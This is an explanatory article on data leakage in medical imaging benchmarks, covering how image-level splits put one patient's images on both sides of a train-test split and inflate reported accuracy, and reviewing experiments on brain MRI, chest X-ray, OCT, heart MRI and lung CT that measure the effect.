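# Data leakage and train-test splits in medical imaging benchmarks

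## Training sets, test sets and what a split must guarantee

A medical imaging benchmark is a public collection of labelled images, such as chest X-rays or brain MRI slices, that researchers use to train and compare diagnostic models. They fit a model to one part of the collection, the training set, then measure how often it is right on another part, the test set, and report this accuracy as the study's main result. The accuracy is too high when information about the test images reached the model during development, a fault known as data leakage. Whether this happens depends largely on the split, the rule that assigns each image to the training or test set.

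Two studies classified the same children's chest X-rays as normal or pneumonia but split them differently. Kundu, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumonia detection in chest X-ray images*, pooled all 5,856 images, drew new splits from them and reported an accuracy of 98.8%. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, kept the official test set released by the dataset's creators and reported 85.8%. The 2021 team combined the votes of three convolutional networks, while the 2026 team used a single vision transformer, and the teams also trained their networks differently. The 13-point gap therefore doesn't measure the effect of the split alone. Later sections examine the possible causes one at a time.

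### How a study arrives at its score

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal parameters until its outputs match the labels of the training images. Researchers compare candidates on a separate validation set to decide which network to use, when to stop training, and how high the predicted probability must be to count as "pneumonia". They should run the model on the test set only after fixing the parameters and all of these choices.

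The test set cannot also serve as the validation set, because the model with the best score is likely to have benefited from luck. Suppose twenty models all have a true accuracy of 90%. On a test set of 200 images, their scores will typically vary by about two points either way, and if their errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will score about 94%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's accuracy by about four points. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, therefore treat any images that guide a decision as development data, whatever the study calls them.

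The *Systematic review of research design and reporting of imaging studies*, which covered convolutional networks for cancer diagnosis, found that half of the studies documented two or fewer parts in their data split. Their reported results may therefore describe performance on validation images, or even on training images. The word "validation" adds to the confusion because many clinicians and regulators use it for the final proof that a product works. Tejani and Klontzas (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, discourage the word. They prefer "internal testing" for a held-out part of the same data and "external testing" for data from elsewhere, such as another hospital.

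Small datasets often call for cross-validation. The researcher divides the data into several folds, often five, and trains one model per fold, testing it on the fold left out of its training. Every image therefore gets one prediction from a model that did not train on it, and the result depends less on a single draw. Cross-validation does not correct a split that assigns the wrong unit, because every fold then has the same flaw and the scores can be similar across folds but still wrong.

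### What the score estimates

Behind the percentage is a claim about people whom the model has not yet seen. Write *f* for the finished model, *X* for an image and *Y* for its correct label, and let *P* be the population in which someone intends to use the model, for instance children with a suspected chest infection at a certain kind of hospital. The quantity of interest is the probability that *f(X)* = *Y* for a new case from *P*. The test accuracy on *n* cases,

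$$\widehat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

is an estimate of that probability, where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The estimate is sound if the development of *f* used nothing from the test cases and if those cases are a fair sample from *P*.

A model's intended use determines what must be new in its test set. Most diagnostic models need to be tested on new patients. A program that follows one known patient over the years can fairly be tested on new scans of that patient, and a model for use across three particular hospitals can be tested on new patients from those three. Baygin and colleagues' rule for designing a split is to decide what will be unfamiliar at deployment and hold out exactly that.

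Counting images also exaggerates how much evidence a test set holds. If each patient contributes about *m* images, and results within a patient correlate with strength ρ, then *N* images are worth roughly

$$N_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. In the example that Baygin and colleagues give, 600 segments of brain-wave recording from 30 people, with ρ = 0.6, carry about as much information as 48 independent segments. This shortage is a separate matter from leakage. Several images of one patient inside the test set make the score less certain without pushing it up; it is images of that patient on *both* sides of the split that can push it up.

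### Why medical datasets are nested

Medical images are grouped at several levels. A hospital sees many patients, a patient may have several examinations, and one MRI examination yields several volumes, each a three-dimensional stack that a dataset builder can cut into dozens of two-dimensional slices. In pathology, the scan of a single glass slide is usually too large for a network to process whole, so researchers cut it into small tiles, often thousands of them. Images in the same group share features. Neighbouring slices show nearly the same tissue, all images of a patient share that patient's anatomy, and images from one hospital reflect its scanners, its software and the kinds of patients that doctors refer there.

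Samples in the training and test sets can be dependent at several levels. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) arranges earlier findings in pathology by level, from tiles within a slide, to slides within a patient, to patients within an institution, and notes that earlier work had examined each level separately.

According to *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), the 3,064 slices in a widely used collection of brain tumour MRI come from only 233 patients, an average of about 13 each. If each slice is assigned at random to training (with 80% probability) or test (20%), a patient with 13 slices has about a 94.5% chance of appearing in both sets (1 − 0.8¹³ − 0.2¹³).

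A split can keep each patient's images together only if the dataset records which images belong to which patient, and not every dataset does. BRISC2025, another brain tumour collection, consists of 6,000 separate slices. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* that its release includes no patient, examination or volume identifiers and no slice numbers. Nobody can confirm from the released files alone that the official split keeps every patient's slices in a single set.

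### Three ways to divide ten images

The invented dataset below has ten images from four patients, and half of the images show pneumonia. Each split puts six images in the training set and four in the test set.

| Image | Patient | Diagnosis | Image-level split | Stratified image-level split | Patient-level split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | pneumonia | training | training | training |
| 2 | A | pneumonia | **test** | **test** | training |
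| 3 | A | pneumonia | **test** | training | training |
| 4 | B | pneumonia | **test** | **test** | **test** |
| 5 | B | pneumonia | training | training | **test** |
| 6 | C | normal | training | training | training |
| 7 | C | normal | **test** | **test** | training |
| 8 | C | normal | training | training | training |
| 9 | D | normal | training | **test** | **test** |
| 10 | D | normal | training | training | **test** |

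An image-level split assigns each image to the training or test set independently, regardless of which patient it came from. Here, three pneumonia images and one normal image were drawn for the test set, and for each of the four, the training set contains another image from the same patient.

A stratified split is a random division that keeps the proportion of each class the same in every part. The one in the table preserves the proportions exactly, with two images of each class in the test set. However, all four patients have images in both the training and test sets, compared with three in the plain random split. Stratification makes results steadier for small or unbalanced datasets, but it does not prevent patient overlap, even though papers sometimes present it as a mark of rigour.

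A patient-level split (also "patient-disjoint" or "subject-wise") keeps all images of one patient in the same part. In the table, patients B and D form the test set, and the model has seen neither. The classes are also balanced, but only by chance. If the draw had picked A and B, the training set would have no pneumonia cases. Some software can balance classes while keeping each patient's images together, though an exact balance may be impossible with few patients. The four test images come from only two people, so they provide limited evidence.

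Scores from two such splits need to be compared with care, because the model is trained and tested on different images in each. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) compares a patient-disjoint split with an image-level split of the 3,064 slices described above, with the same number of images and the same class counts in every fold. According to the paper, the difference in score is still not purely an effect of patient identity, because the composition of the folds also changes.

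### Leakage and a changed population

*Don't Push the Button!* (2024) notes that the literature has no agreed formal definition of leakage. A workable one is information that is available during training or model selection but would not be available for a new case, so that the test score overstates performance. Huang and colleagues list five forms of leakage in imaging. In four of them, related images fall on both sides of the split: exact copies, near-duplicates (resized, recompressed or lightly altered copies), different images of one patient, or adjacent slices of one volume. In the fifth, researchers compute something from the whole dataset before they divide it.

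That last form is easy to overlook because no test image enters the training set. Baygin and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 measurements of pure noise and 60 random labels. Selecting the measurements that best match all 60 labels before cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Repeating the selection inside each training fold lowers the accuracy to 51.7%, about what guessing would give.

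Related patients can also cause leakage. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) compares putting one twin in the training set and the other in the test set to duplicating a person with some noise added. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning-based science, advises accounting for such dependencies when splitting the data, for instance by keeping all of a patient's samples in the same set.

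A test set that is independent of the training data can still mislead if it represents the wrong population. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) cites a study of autism diagnosis that left out borderline cases. Excluding these hard cases would have inflated the score even if every test subject had been new to the model. Kapoor and Narayanan count this as leakage, along with patient overlap, but separating the two is more useful here because they behave differently and need different fixes.

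Dependence between training and test data normally raises the score. A difference in population can raise or lower it. A test set without borderline cases is easier, and one from a hospital with unfamiliar scanners is probably harder. Regrouping images by patient can remove patient overlap, but it will not add borderline cases that nobody collected. A fall in accuracy on a new test set doesn't prove that the old one leaked, because the new patients may be different. The official test set of the chest X-rays seems to be such a case. Vangala and colleagues found that it differs measurably from the training images, and they found no near-duplicates between the two sets at their main similarity threshold.

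Regulators treat representativeness and independence separately. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), a set of ten principles from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), has one principle on data that represent the intended patients and another on test sets that are independent of training sets. The second lists patients, sites and data acquisition as possible sources of dependence, so a patient-level split may satisfy only part of it.

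### The metrics

A confusion matrix for a yes-or-no diagnosis shows the four possible outcomes. The counts in the matrix below are derived from the averages that Vangala and colleagues report for their vision transformer on 618 official test images, and are rounded to whole images.

| | Model predicts pneumonia | Model predicts normal |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia (386 images) | 385 true positives (TP) | 1 false negative (FN) |
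| Normal (232 images) | 87 false positives (FP) | 145 true negatives (TN) |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, which is (385 + 145) / 618, or 85.8%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model detects, which is 385 / 386, or 99.7%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly labels as healthy, which is 145 / 232, or 62.5%. This model almost never misses pneumonia, but it raises a false alarm for more than a third of the normal images.

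Accuracy hides that weakness because pneumonia is the larger class. A program that always answered "pneumonia" would score 62.5%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each class, does not depend on how common each class is. It is 50% for that program and 81.1% for the transformer.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely predictions and labels agree, using all four cells:

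$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

It runs from −1 through 0, the level of guessing, to 1 for a perfect result. Here it is 0.71.

All of these change when someone moves the cut-off above which a probability counts as "pneumonia", but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. The same transformer reaches 0.974, so it ranks the images very well, and many of its false alarms come from a cut-off that suited the validation images better than the test images.

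Studies usually weight every image equally when they compute these metrics. In a dataset of slices, a patient with twenty slices therefore counts ten times as much as a patient with two, unless the researchers first combine the predictions for each patient.

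## Why images of one patient on both sides of a split raise the score

An image-level split can raise the score because a network that recognises the patient can return the right label without recognising the disease. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with an invented test for Parkinson's disease that uses only walking speed. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's walk at 0.6 and 0.2. A model trained on three of these people and tested on the fourth will be right about half the time. Suppose a researcher instead records each person's speed ten times and assigns the forty records to training and test at random. When a record of 0.4 is in the test set, the training set holds other records of 0.4, all labelled "healthy", so the model answers correctly. It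 scores 100% this way, but it would be no help in diagnosing a fifth person.

### From a familiar patient to a correct answer

A network can learn from any feature that correlates with the label, whether it comes from the disease or from the person. Images of one patient share anatomy and scanner noise, and in many datasets they also share a label. In the brain tumour collection described earlier, each of the 233 patient identifiers has a single tumour type, according to *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*. The network can therefore reduce its training error by linking the features of one patient's head to "glioma". If another slice of that head is in the test set, its features are similar and the network outputs "glioma" again, which counts as correct even if nothing about the tumour contributed to the answer.

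For the score to rise, the network only has to produce more similar features for two images of the same person than for images of different people with the same disease. Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*, call this effect identity confounding.

Overlap can raise the score even when the label varies within a person. Saeb and colleagues also analysed phone-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities, such as sitting and climbing stairs. Everyone did all six, so knowing the person did not reveal the activity. With only two people in the data, the error was about 2% when records of the same person fell on both sides of the split and 27% when they did not. With thirty people, the error without overlap fell to about 7%, while the error with overlap hardly changed. It is easier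 for a model to recognise that someone is climbing stairs if it has already trained on recordings of that person doing so.

### How well networks recognise patients

A neural network can easily match chest X-rays of the same person. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a network to judge whether two X-rays show the same person, using ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. On patients who were not in its training set, the network reached an AUROC of 0.994. In a second experiment, the closest match to a given X-ray came from the right patient 99.6% of the time at full resolution and 97.6% of the time at 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for diagnostic networks. One version of the network recognised 86% of same-patient pairs even when the X-rays were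 taken twelve years apart. Maps of the image regions that influenced its output mainly highlighted the shape of the lungs and ribs, although the team suspected that noise patterns specific to a patient's images might also help.

That network was trained to match patients, which a diagnostic network is not. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, therefore tested five encoders, networks that turn a scan into a list of numbers, none of which had been trained on identity. For each scan in two collections of repeat brain MRI, they looked up the most similar other scan. With the most revealing encoder, that scan came from the same person 99.4% of the time in a collection of 69 people and 92.1% of the time in one of 150. An encoder trained on ordinary photographs reached 97.5% and 82.4%, while random guessing would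 give about 1%. An encoder trained to outline organs did much worse, with only 13.9% correct matches in the larger collection. Fifteen anatomical measurements, compared without a neural network, gave 75.0% there, so brain shape alone carries much of the identifying information.

Bajar and colleagues also mention a dispute over an earlier study of this kind, in which critics traced the matches to near-identical images rather than any special ability of the models. This distinction matters for privacy research but less for a train-test split, because a model can get the answer just as well from a near-identical training image of the same patient.

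The problem affects microscope images of tissue as well as X-rays and MRI. In *Re-identification from histopathology images*, Ganz, Ammeling and colleagues (2025) used relatively simple networks to match tissue images to patients. Human readers find the task much harder, which may be one reason researchers overlook the problem. In *Radiologists' memory as a data protection risk*, 33 radiologists read ten chest X-rays and, at least a day later, twelve more, half of which were follow-up images of patients from the first set. They remembered 50% of the returning patients and wrongly "remembered" 20% of the new ones. But they worked from memory, whereas the networks could compare images directly.

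### How often a test image has a sibling in training

Call two images of the same patient siblings. Suppose a patient has *m* images and each goes to the training set with probability *p*, independently of the others. A test image from this patient has *m* − 1 siblings, and the chance that every one of them misses the training set is (1 − *p*)^(*m* − 1). The chance that at least one sibling is in training is therefore about

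$$1-(1-p)^{m-1}.$$

It is only "about" because real splits usually fix the size of the training set in advance, which makes the draws slightly dependent.

For a dataset with one photograph of each eye, *m* = 2. If 80% of the images go to training, a test image has an 80% chance that the photograph of the patient's other eye is in the training set. A third image per patient raises the chance of a match to 96%. For a patient with 13 slices, the chance that a test slice has no other slice from the same patient in training is 0.2¹², or about four in a billion. The 94.5% in the previous section is lower because it counts patients instead of test images. Nearly all of the other 5.5% is the chance that all 13 slices go to training, which leaves the patient with no images in the test set.

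A larger training share makes overlap more likely. In ten-fold cross-validation, each model trains on 90% of the images, so when one of a patient's eyes is in the test set, the chance that the other is in the training set rises to 90%.

Patients rarely contribute equal numbers of images, so putting the average into the formula can give a misleading result. If 50 patients have one image each and another 50 have seven each, the average is four, for which the formula gives 99.2%. But 50 of the 400 images are their patient's only image, so the true share of exposed test images is about 87.5%. Applying the formula to each patient and then averaging over images gives the correct share. If a dataset includes patient identifiers, it is simpler to count the exposed images directly.

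Write λ for the share of test images that have a sibling in training. The reported accuracy is then a mixture:

$$A_{\text{reported}}=\lambda\,A_{\text{exposed}}+(1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{unexposed}}.$$

Suppose a model is right on 80% of eye photographs from new patients and on 95% of those from patients whose other eye it trained on. If the second group makes up 80% of the test set (λ = 0.8), the study will report an accuracy of 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. If the unexposed images are typical of new patients, the score is inflated by λ(*A*exposed − *A*unexposed), which is 12 points here. With 13 slices per patient, λ is practically 1, so the reported figure is essentially the accuracy on patients the model trained on, and the test set has almost no unexposed images to measure the difference.

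Heavy overlap does not always mean a large error, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. In the tumour collection, four networks reached a balanced accuracy of 92% to 95% on new patients, so overlap could add at most 5 to 8 points. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* reports an attempt to measure the effect of siblings directly. The test slices stayed the same, while one version of the training set contained their siblings and the other replaced those siblings with slices of the same tumour type from other patients. With siblings from every eligible test patient in training, balanced accuracy was higher by 5.9 and 0.2 points for one network in two folds, and by 4.5 and 1.9 points for another. Only the 5.9-point difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Siblings also share scanner characteristics and tumour location,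 so the experiment could not show how much of the gain came from recognising the patient.

### Fewer cases than images

The previous section's formula for effective sample size shows how little independent evidence the 3,064 tumour slices hold. They come to 13.15 per patient, and ρ here measures how closely the model's successes and failures agree within a patient. Assuming ρ = 0.5,

$$N_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{3064}{1+12.15\times 0.5}\approx 433.$$

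If the model were always right or always wrong on all of a patient's slices (ρ = 1), the collection would carry as much information as 233 independent cases, one per patient. With an effective sample size of 433, an accuracy of 94% has a standard error of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 if every slice counted as independent. Confidence intervals should therefore use the patient as the unit of analysis.

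Those 433 cases are for the whole collection. A patient-level test set with a fifth of the slices has about 613 slices from some 47 patients, and the formula gives only about 87 cases for it. For an image-level test set of the same size, the formula gives about 338 cases, because the slices come from nearly all 233 patients, two or three from each. But nearly all of those patients are also in the training set, so the study gets a more precise estimate of performance on patients the model has already seen, not on new patients.

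### Slices of one brain: Yagis and colleagues

An earlier study reported 96.25% accuracy in detecting Alzheimer's disease from the brain scans of 200 people, but its published code showed that it had split the data by slice. In response, Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues ran the same experiments with both slice-level and person-level splits in *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (2021).

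The researchers used four datasets. OASIS-200 (the same 200 people) and ADNI include patients with Alzheimer's disease and healthy people, while PPMI and Versilia include patients newly diagnosed with Parkinson's disease and healthy people. From each person's scan, they kept the eight horizontal slices with the most varied grey levels. They then trained three pretrained two-dimensional networks: a VGG16 with only its last layers retrained, a VGG16 with all layers retrained, and a ResNet-18. They cross-validated each network twice, once with all of a person's slices in the same fold and once with the slices shuffled across folds. With eight slices per person and at least 80% of the data in training, more than 99.99% of the shuffled test slices would have another slice from the same person in the training data.

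The team also made two variants of OASIS-200. For one, they drew ten random subsets of 34 people to imitate a small clinical study. For the other, they gave each person a random label. The table gives the range of test accuracy across the three networks.

| Dataset | People | Subject-level split | Slice-level split | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASIS-200 (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 66–69% | 94–99% | 28–31 |
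| ADNI (Alzheimer's) | 200 | 66–70% | 95–97% | 25–29 |
| PPMI (Parkinson's) | 200 | 47–48% | 94–96% | 46–48 |
| Versilia (Parkinson's) | 34 | 43–54% | 93–98% | 41–55 |
| OASIS-34 (Alzheimer's) | 34 | 54–57% | 99% | 41–45 |
| OASIS with random labels | 200 | 49–53% | 94–96% | 43–46 |

In their abstract, Yagis and colleagues report gains of 29 to 55 points for the four main datasets. Across all three networks, the gains range from 25 to 55 points.

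Accuracy under the slice-level split is almost the same in every row, however hard the task. On the Parkinson's datasets, the networks did no better than chance on people outside the training set, but scored 93% to 98% under the slice-level split. Cutting the Alzheimer's dataset from 200 people to 34 lowered the networks' accuracy on new people but not their slice-level accuracy, which rose for the two VGG16 versions. A network can recognize individuals more easily when the dataset has fewer of them, but it also has fewer examples from which to learn the signs of disease.

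The random labels show that recognising people is enough to raise the score. Each person was given one random label, which all eight of their slices shared. Signs of Alzheimer's disease, age and sex could not predict a new person's label except by luck, so the model could learn only which label belonged to which person. This gave about 95% accuracy under the slice-level split but didn't help with new people, as the subject-level accuracy of about 50% confirms. If each slice had been given its own random label, recognising the person would not have helped, and both splits should have given about 50%.

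This shows that identity alone can produce scores as high as those in the original study, though the networks may have used both identity and disease when the labels were real. The gap between scores with and without leakage also depends on how well the networks were trained. Yagis and colleagues acknowledge that theirs overfitted heavily under the subject-level split, often with near-perfect accuracy on the training set, and that better training might have raised the scores under that split and narrowed the gap.

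### Repeated scans in three dimensions

When a network takes the whole volume as one input, slices of the same scan cannot end up on both sides of a split, but scans of the same person from different visits still can. Rumala (2023), in *How You Split Matters*, studied this using a three-dimensional DenseNet121 to distinguish Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment and normal ageing in 350 scans of 111 people from ADNI.

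On T1-weighted MRI, a common type, mean accuracy was 67.1% when all of a person's scans stayed in the same fold (a subject-wise split) and 97.3% when different visits could fall into different folds (a visit-wise split). Rumala then tested the trained models on 90 scans from 26 new people, where guessing would give 33%. The subject-wise models scored 42.2% and the visit-wise models 38.7%, with no statistically significant difference between the splitting methods. The visit-wise split had therefore raised the accuracy estimate by 30 points without producing a detectably better model.

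Keeping each person's scans together removed one source of error, but the subject-wise estimate was still 25 points too high. Rumala suspects that the models had too few people to learn from. With only 26 people in the new set, chance or a difference between the two groups could also explain part of the drop.

Repeated scans sometimes have a smaller effect. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) cites an earlier experiment on repeat scans in which an image-level split added 8 points to the score.

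### New patients or known ones

Saeb and colleagues argued that validation should mimic clinical use, which for diagnosis means a subject-wise split. Max Little, who had reviewed their paper, disagreed that this is always right. The journal published his objections, comments from a second reviewer, Gaël Varoquaux, and a reply from Saeb and colleagues in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017).

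Little's main objection was statistical. Suppose each record is generated by picking a person at random and then drawing from that person's own range of values. The records form clusters, one per person, so a flexible model can learn to identify people. Yet each record is still an independent draw from the same overall mixture, as ordinary cross-validation assumes. Splitting by record preserves this property, whereas splitting by person breaks it because the training and test records then come from different clusters. Little showed that some real data fit this description. In voice recordings from people with Parkinson's disease, the values of one measurement differed between each person and all the others, while successive recordings of the same person were almost uncorrelated.

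His second explanation for the lower scores under subject-wise validation was that removing a whole person from training may remove part of the pattern that links the measurements to the disease, so the model underfits. He also warned that a subject-wise split can give false assurance. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a model can use signs of age to predict the diagnosis, and keeping each person's records on one side of the split will not reveal this.

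Saeb and colleagues replied that, with record-wise validation on a small group, a model could appear to diagnose Parkinson's disease from the length of a person's nose. They implied that start-ups using such a model for diagnosis would fail.

The statistical objection holds when future records come from the same people as the training records. But a diagnostic model will be used on people outside the dataset, whose records may well differ from everything in training, and the test should include that difficulty. Varoquaux expressed the choice mathematically. If the model is for new patients, the expected error must average over patients, and each patient belongs entirely in training or entirely in test. If the model will predict the future of patients whose earlier records it was trained on, the expected error is conditional on the patient, who should then appear in both.

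A simulation in the original paper supports this for diagnosis. Saeb and colleagues generated data for up to 32 artificial people and tested the trained models on ten more. The subject-wise error estimate was close to the true error on those ten, but the record-wise estimate was far too low, especially when the data covered few people. But Saeb and colleagues chose the structure of these data, and Little called the simulation a toy model.

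Chaibub Neto and colleagues later tested the underfitting explanation on real recordings. Like Yagis and colleagues, they gave people random labels, but they repeated the shuffle 1,000 times to find the range of scores that identity alone could produce. With voice recordings from 22 people and a record-wise split, the shuffled labels gave AUROCs centred on 0.95. The model scored no higher with the real labels than with a typical shuffle, so it had learned to identify the speakers but little or nothing about Parkinson's disease. With recordings of finger tapping, it scored higher with the real labels than with most of the shuffles. The team did find signs of underfitting under the subject-wise split, which they expected more participants to reduce, but underfitting cannot explain an AUROC of 0.95 on random labels.

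Another check is to train the model to predict the person's identity instead of the diagnosis. In *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism*, researchers did this with movement data and a record-wise split, and the classifiers identified every participant correctly.

A random split by record is still wrong for a model that will follow known patients. It puts some later scans in the training set and some earlier ones in the test set, so the model can use a patient's later condition to "predict" an earlier one. The sound split puts each patient's earlier scans in the training set and the later ones in the test set.

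## How much patient overlap inflates results across imaging types

Researchers have measured the effect of patient overlap by training the same kind of network with an image-level split and with a patient-level split. The image-level score was higher by less than one percentage point for some blood-cell classifiers, and by as much as 55 points in Yagis and colleagues' brain MRI experiment. Gains in points are hard to compare when the starting scores differ, so it also helps to compare the share of errors that disappears. A rise from 80% to 90% and a rise from 98% to 99% both halve the errors, although the first is ten times as large in points.

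### Brain tumour slices in matched folds

The best-controlled measurement uses the 3,064 brain tumour slices from 233 patients. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* compares the collection's own five folds, which keep each patient's slices together, with five image-level folds that the researchers drew. The two sets of folds match in size and class counts, but in the image-level set 224 of the 233 patients have slices in more than one fold. The researchers found no exact copies among the slices and little sign of near-duplicates from different patients, so repeated images are unlikely to explain a difference in score.

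They trained four convolutional networks, all pretrained on ordinary photographs, with the same settings under both splits. They tested each network after ten passes through the training data, so no test score influenced when training stopped. For the confidence intervals, they resampled whole patients instead of single slices. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Network | Patient-level split | Image-level split | Gain in points (95% interval) | Errors removed |
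|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 93.9% | 98.2% | 4.3 (2.4 to 6.7) | 70% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.5% | 97.1% | 4.6 (2.8 to 6.9) | 61% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 92.5% | 96.7% | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.3) | 56% |
| DenseNet121 | 94.6% | 97.7% | 3.2 (1.4 to 5.3) | 58% |

ResNet50's balanced accuracy rises from 0.939 under the patient-level split to 0.982 under the image-level split, which cuts its balanced error by 70%, from 6.14% to 1.84%. It misclassifies 164 of the 3,064 slices under the patient-level split and 45 under the image-level split. About half of the 164 are meningiomas, the tumor type with the fewest slices in the collection.

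Overlap also made the networks' probabilities look more trustworthy. When a well-calibrated network gives its answers a probability of 90%, about 90% of them are correct. The average gap between ResNet50's probabilities and its actual accuracy was 3.2 points under the patient-level split and 0.3 points under the image-level split, so the image-level split greatly underestimates the gap for new patients.

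DenseNet121 ranked first under the patient-level split and ResNet50 under the image-level split. The difference between them was small enough to be due to chance under both splits, and the ranking did not reverse again when the researchers drew three new pairs of splits or retrained the two networks with two new random seeds. Patient overlap still raised scores by between 3.1 and 4.7 points in every repeat.

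The fixed-test experiment in the previous section was a more direct attempt to measure the effect of siblings, but only one of its four gains was statistically significant.

In that experiment, the researchers also varied the share of eligible test patients with sibling slices in training from 25% to 100%, and the benefit of siblings did not grow steadily. This is weak evidence against patient recognition because they calculated the trend only from exposed patients, whose own slices should help about as much whether or not other patients are exposed. All 16 comparisons on exposed patients favoured training on siblings, though these comparisons are not independent because they share data.

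In a further test, the researchers hid parts of the images. With the tumour hidden, the trained networks still reached a balanced accuracy of about 80% to 93%, which suggests that they can get most answers right from the tumour's surroundings. With only the tumour visible, balanced accuracy fell to between 36% and 48%, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. This could be because images with so much blacked out look very different from the training images. The surroundings reflect the scanner and the tumour's position as well as the patient's anatomy, so this test could not isolate recognition of the patient either.

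The patient identifiers are uncertain as well. Ignoring the letters at the end of certain identifiers would merge 42 of them into 18. If the merged identifiers belong to the same people, the patient-level folds contain some overlap, and the measured gain is probably too small. Without the 734 slices in merged groups that crossed folds, ResNet50's gain was 5.0 points instead of 4.3. But all of those slices show gliomas, so leaving them out also changed the mix of tumours.

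Another experiment on brain tumour MRI gives stronger evidence that the gain comes from links between training and test images. *Does the Quantum Layer Help?* (2026) reports results separately for test images with and without such links. When a stricter split removed the links, small classifiers on top of an unchanged pretrained network lost 2.3 to 6.9 points of accuracy on images that had shared only a patient with the training data. On the 750 images that never had a detected link, some models improved and others got worse, with an average change of 0.4 points. If the stricter split had simply produced worse models, accuracy should have fallen on both groups.

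### Slices from eyes, breasts, hearts and lungs

Earlier studies of sliced scans found larger gains, though most had weaker controls. In *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification*, Tampu, Eklund and Haj-Hosseini (2022) used three public collections of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which use light to image tissue in thin cross-sections. One collection covers breast tissue from 45 people, another covers retinas from 45 people, and the third covers retinas from 5,319 patients and exists in two versions. The team trained LightOCT, a convolutional network, 50 times under each split, using ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation.

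Splitting by image instead of by volume or person raised the Matthews correlation coefficient from 0.88 to 0.96 for breast tissue and from 0.43 to 0.85 for the small retina collection. For the two versions of the large retina collection, it rose from 0.59 to 0.71 and from 0.60 to 0.67. Overall, the coefficient rose by 0.07 to 0.43 and accuracy by about 4 to 30 points.

The older version of the large collection came with an official split that was worse than a random image-level split. Tampu and colleagues found a 92% overlap between its training and test sets, including images that appeared in both. LightOCT reached a coefficient of 0.89 on that split, 0.30 higher than on a patient-level split of the same version. The next version's official split has no overlap, and LightOCT reached 0.64 on it.

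The gap was even wider in heart MRI. In *More slices, less truth*, Glavaški and Velicki (2022) used scans of 45 people in four groups: two kinds of heart failure, a thickened left ventricle, and healthy hearts. A pretrained ResNet-50 had an error rate of 2.1% when the test set was a random 10% of the images, but 46.8% when the test set was every image of one held-out person from each group. The researchers also trained the network to identify the person instead of the disease. It chose correctly among all 45 people 98.5% of the time, far more reliably than it diagnosed people it had not seen.

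The 46.8% comes from only four people, and four others might have given a very different figure. In a second set of experiments, Glavaški and Velicki trained nine pretrained networks to separate thickened from healthy hearts in a more uniform set of images, then tested them on one person from each group. Error rates in this small test were unstable, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the network and on whether training included randomly altered copies of the images.

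For lung CT, the published estimate of inflation combines the effects of patient overlap and near-duplicate images. In *Are deep learning classification results obtained on CT scans fair and interpretable?*, Ashames, Demir and colleagues (2024) took 1,222 slices showing 161 lung nodules from the public LIDC-IDRI collection and added four slightly rotated copies of each slice before splitting. Three networks reached 98% to 99% accuracy under the image-level split and 69% to 74% under the patient-level split. But the image-level split put 64% of the images in the training set, so the chance that the training set held another version of a test image's slice was about 98% (1 − 0.36⁴). The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the 25-to-30-point gap comes from these copies.

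The patient-level networks may have learned little about malignancy. About 75% of the slices show malignant nodules, so labeling every slice malignant would score about 75% on the whole collection. Ashames and colleagues also tested all the networks on 127 images from 16 further patients. The networks scored 64% to 72% after training under the patient-level split and 37% to 74% after training under the image-level split. Labeling every image malignant would have scored 73%. Two of the three architectures did much worse on these patients after training with overlap than without it. In Rumala's Alzheimer's experiment, by contrast, overlap inflated the estimate without producing a detectably worse model.

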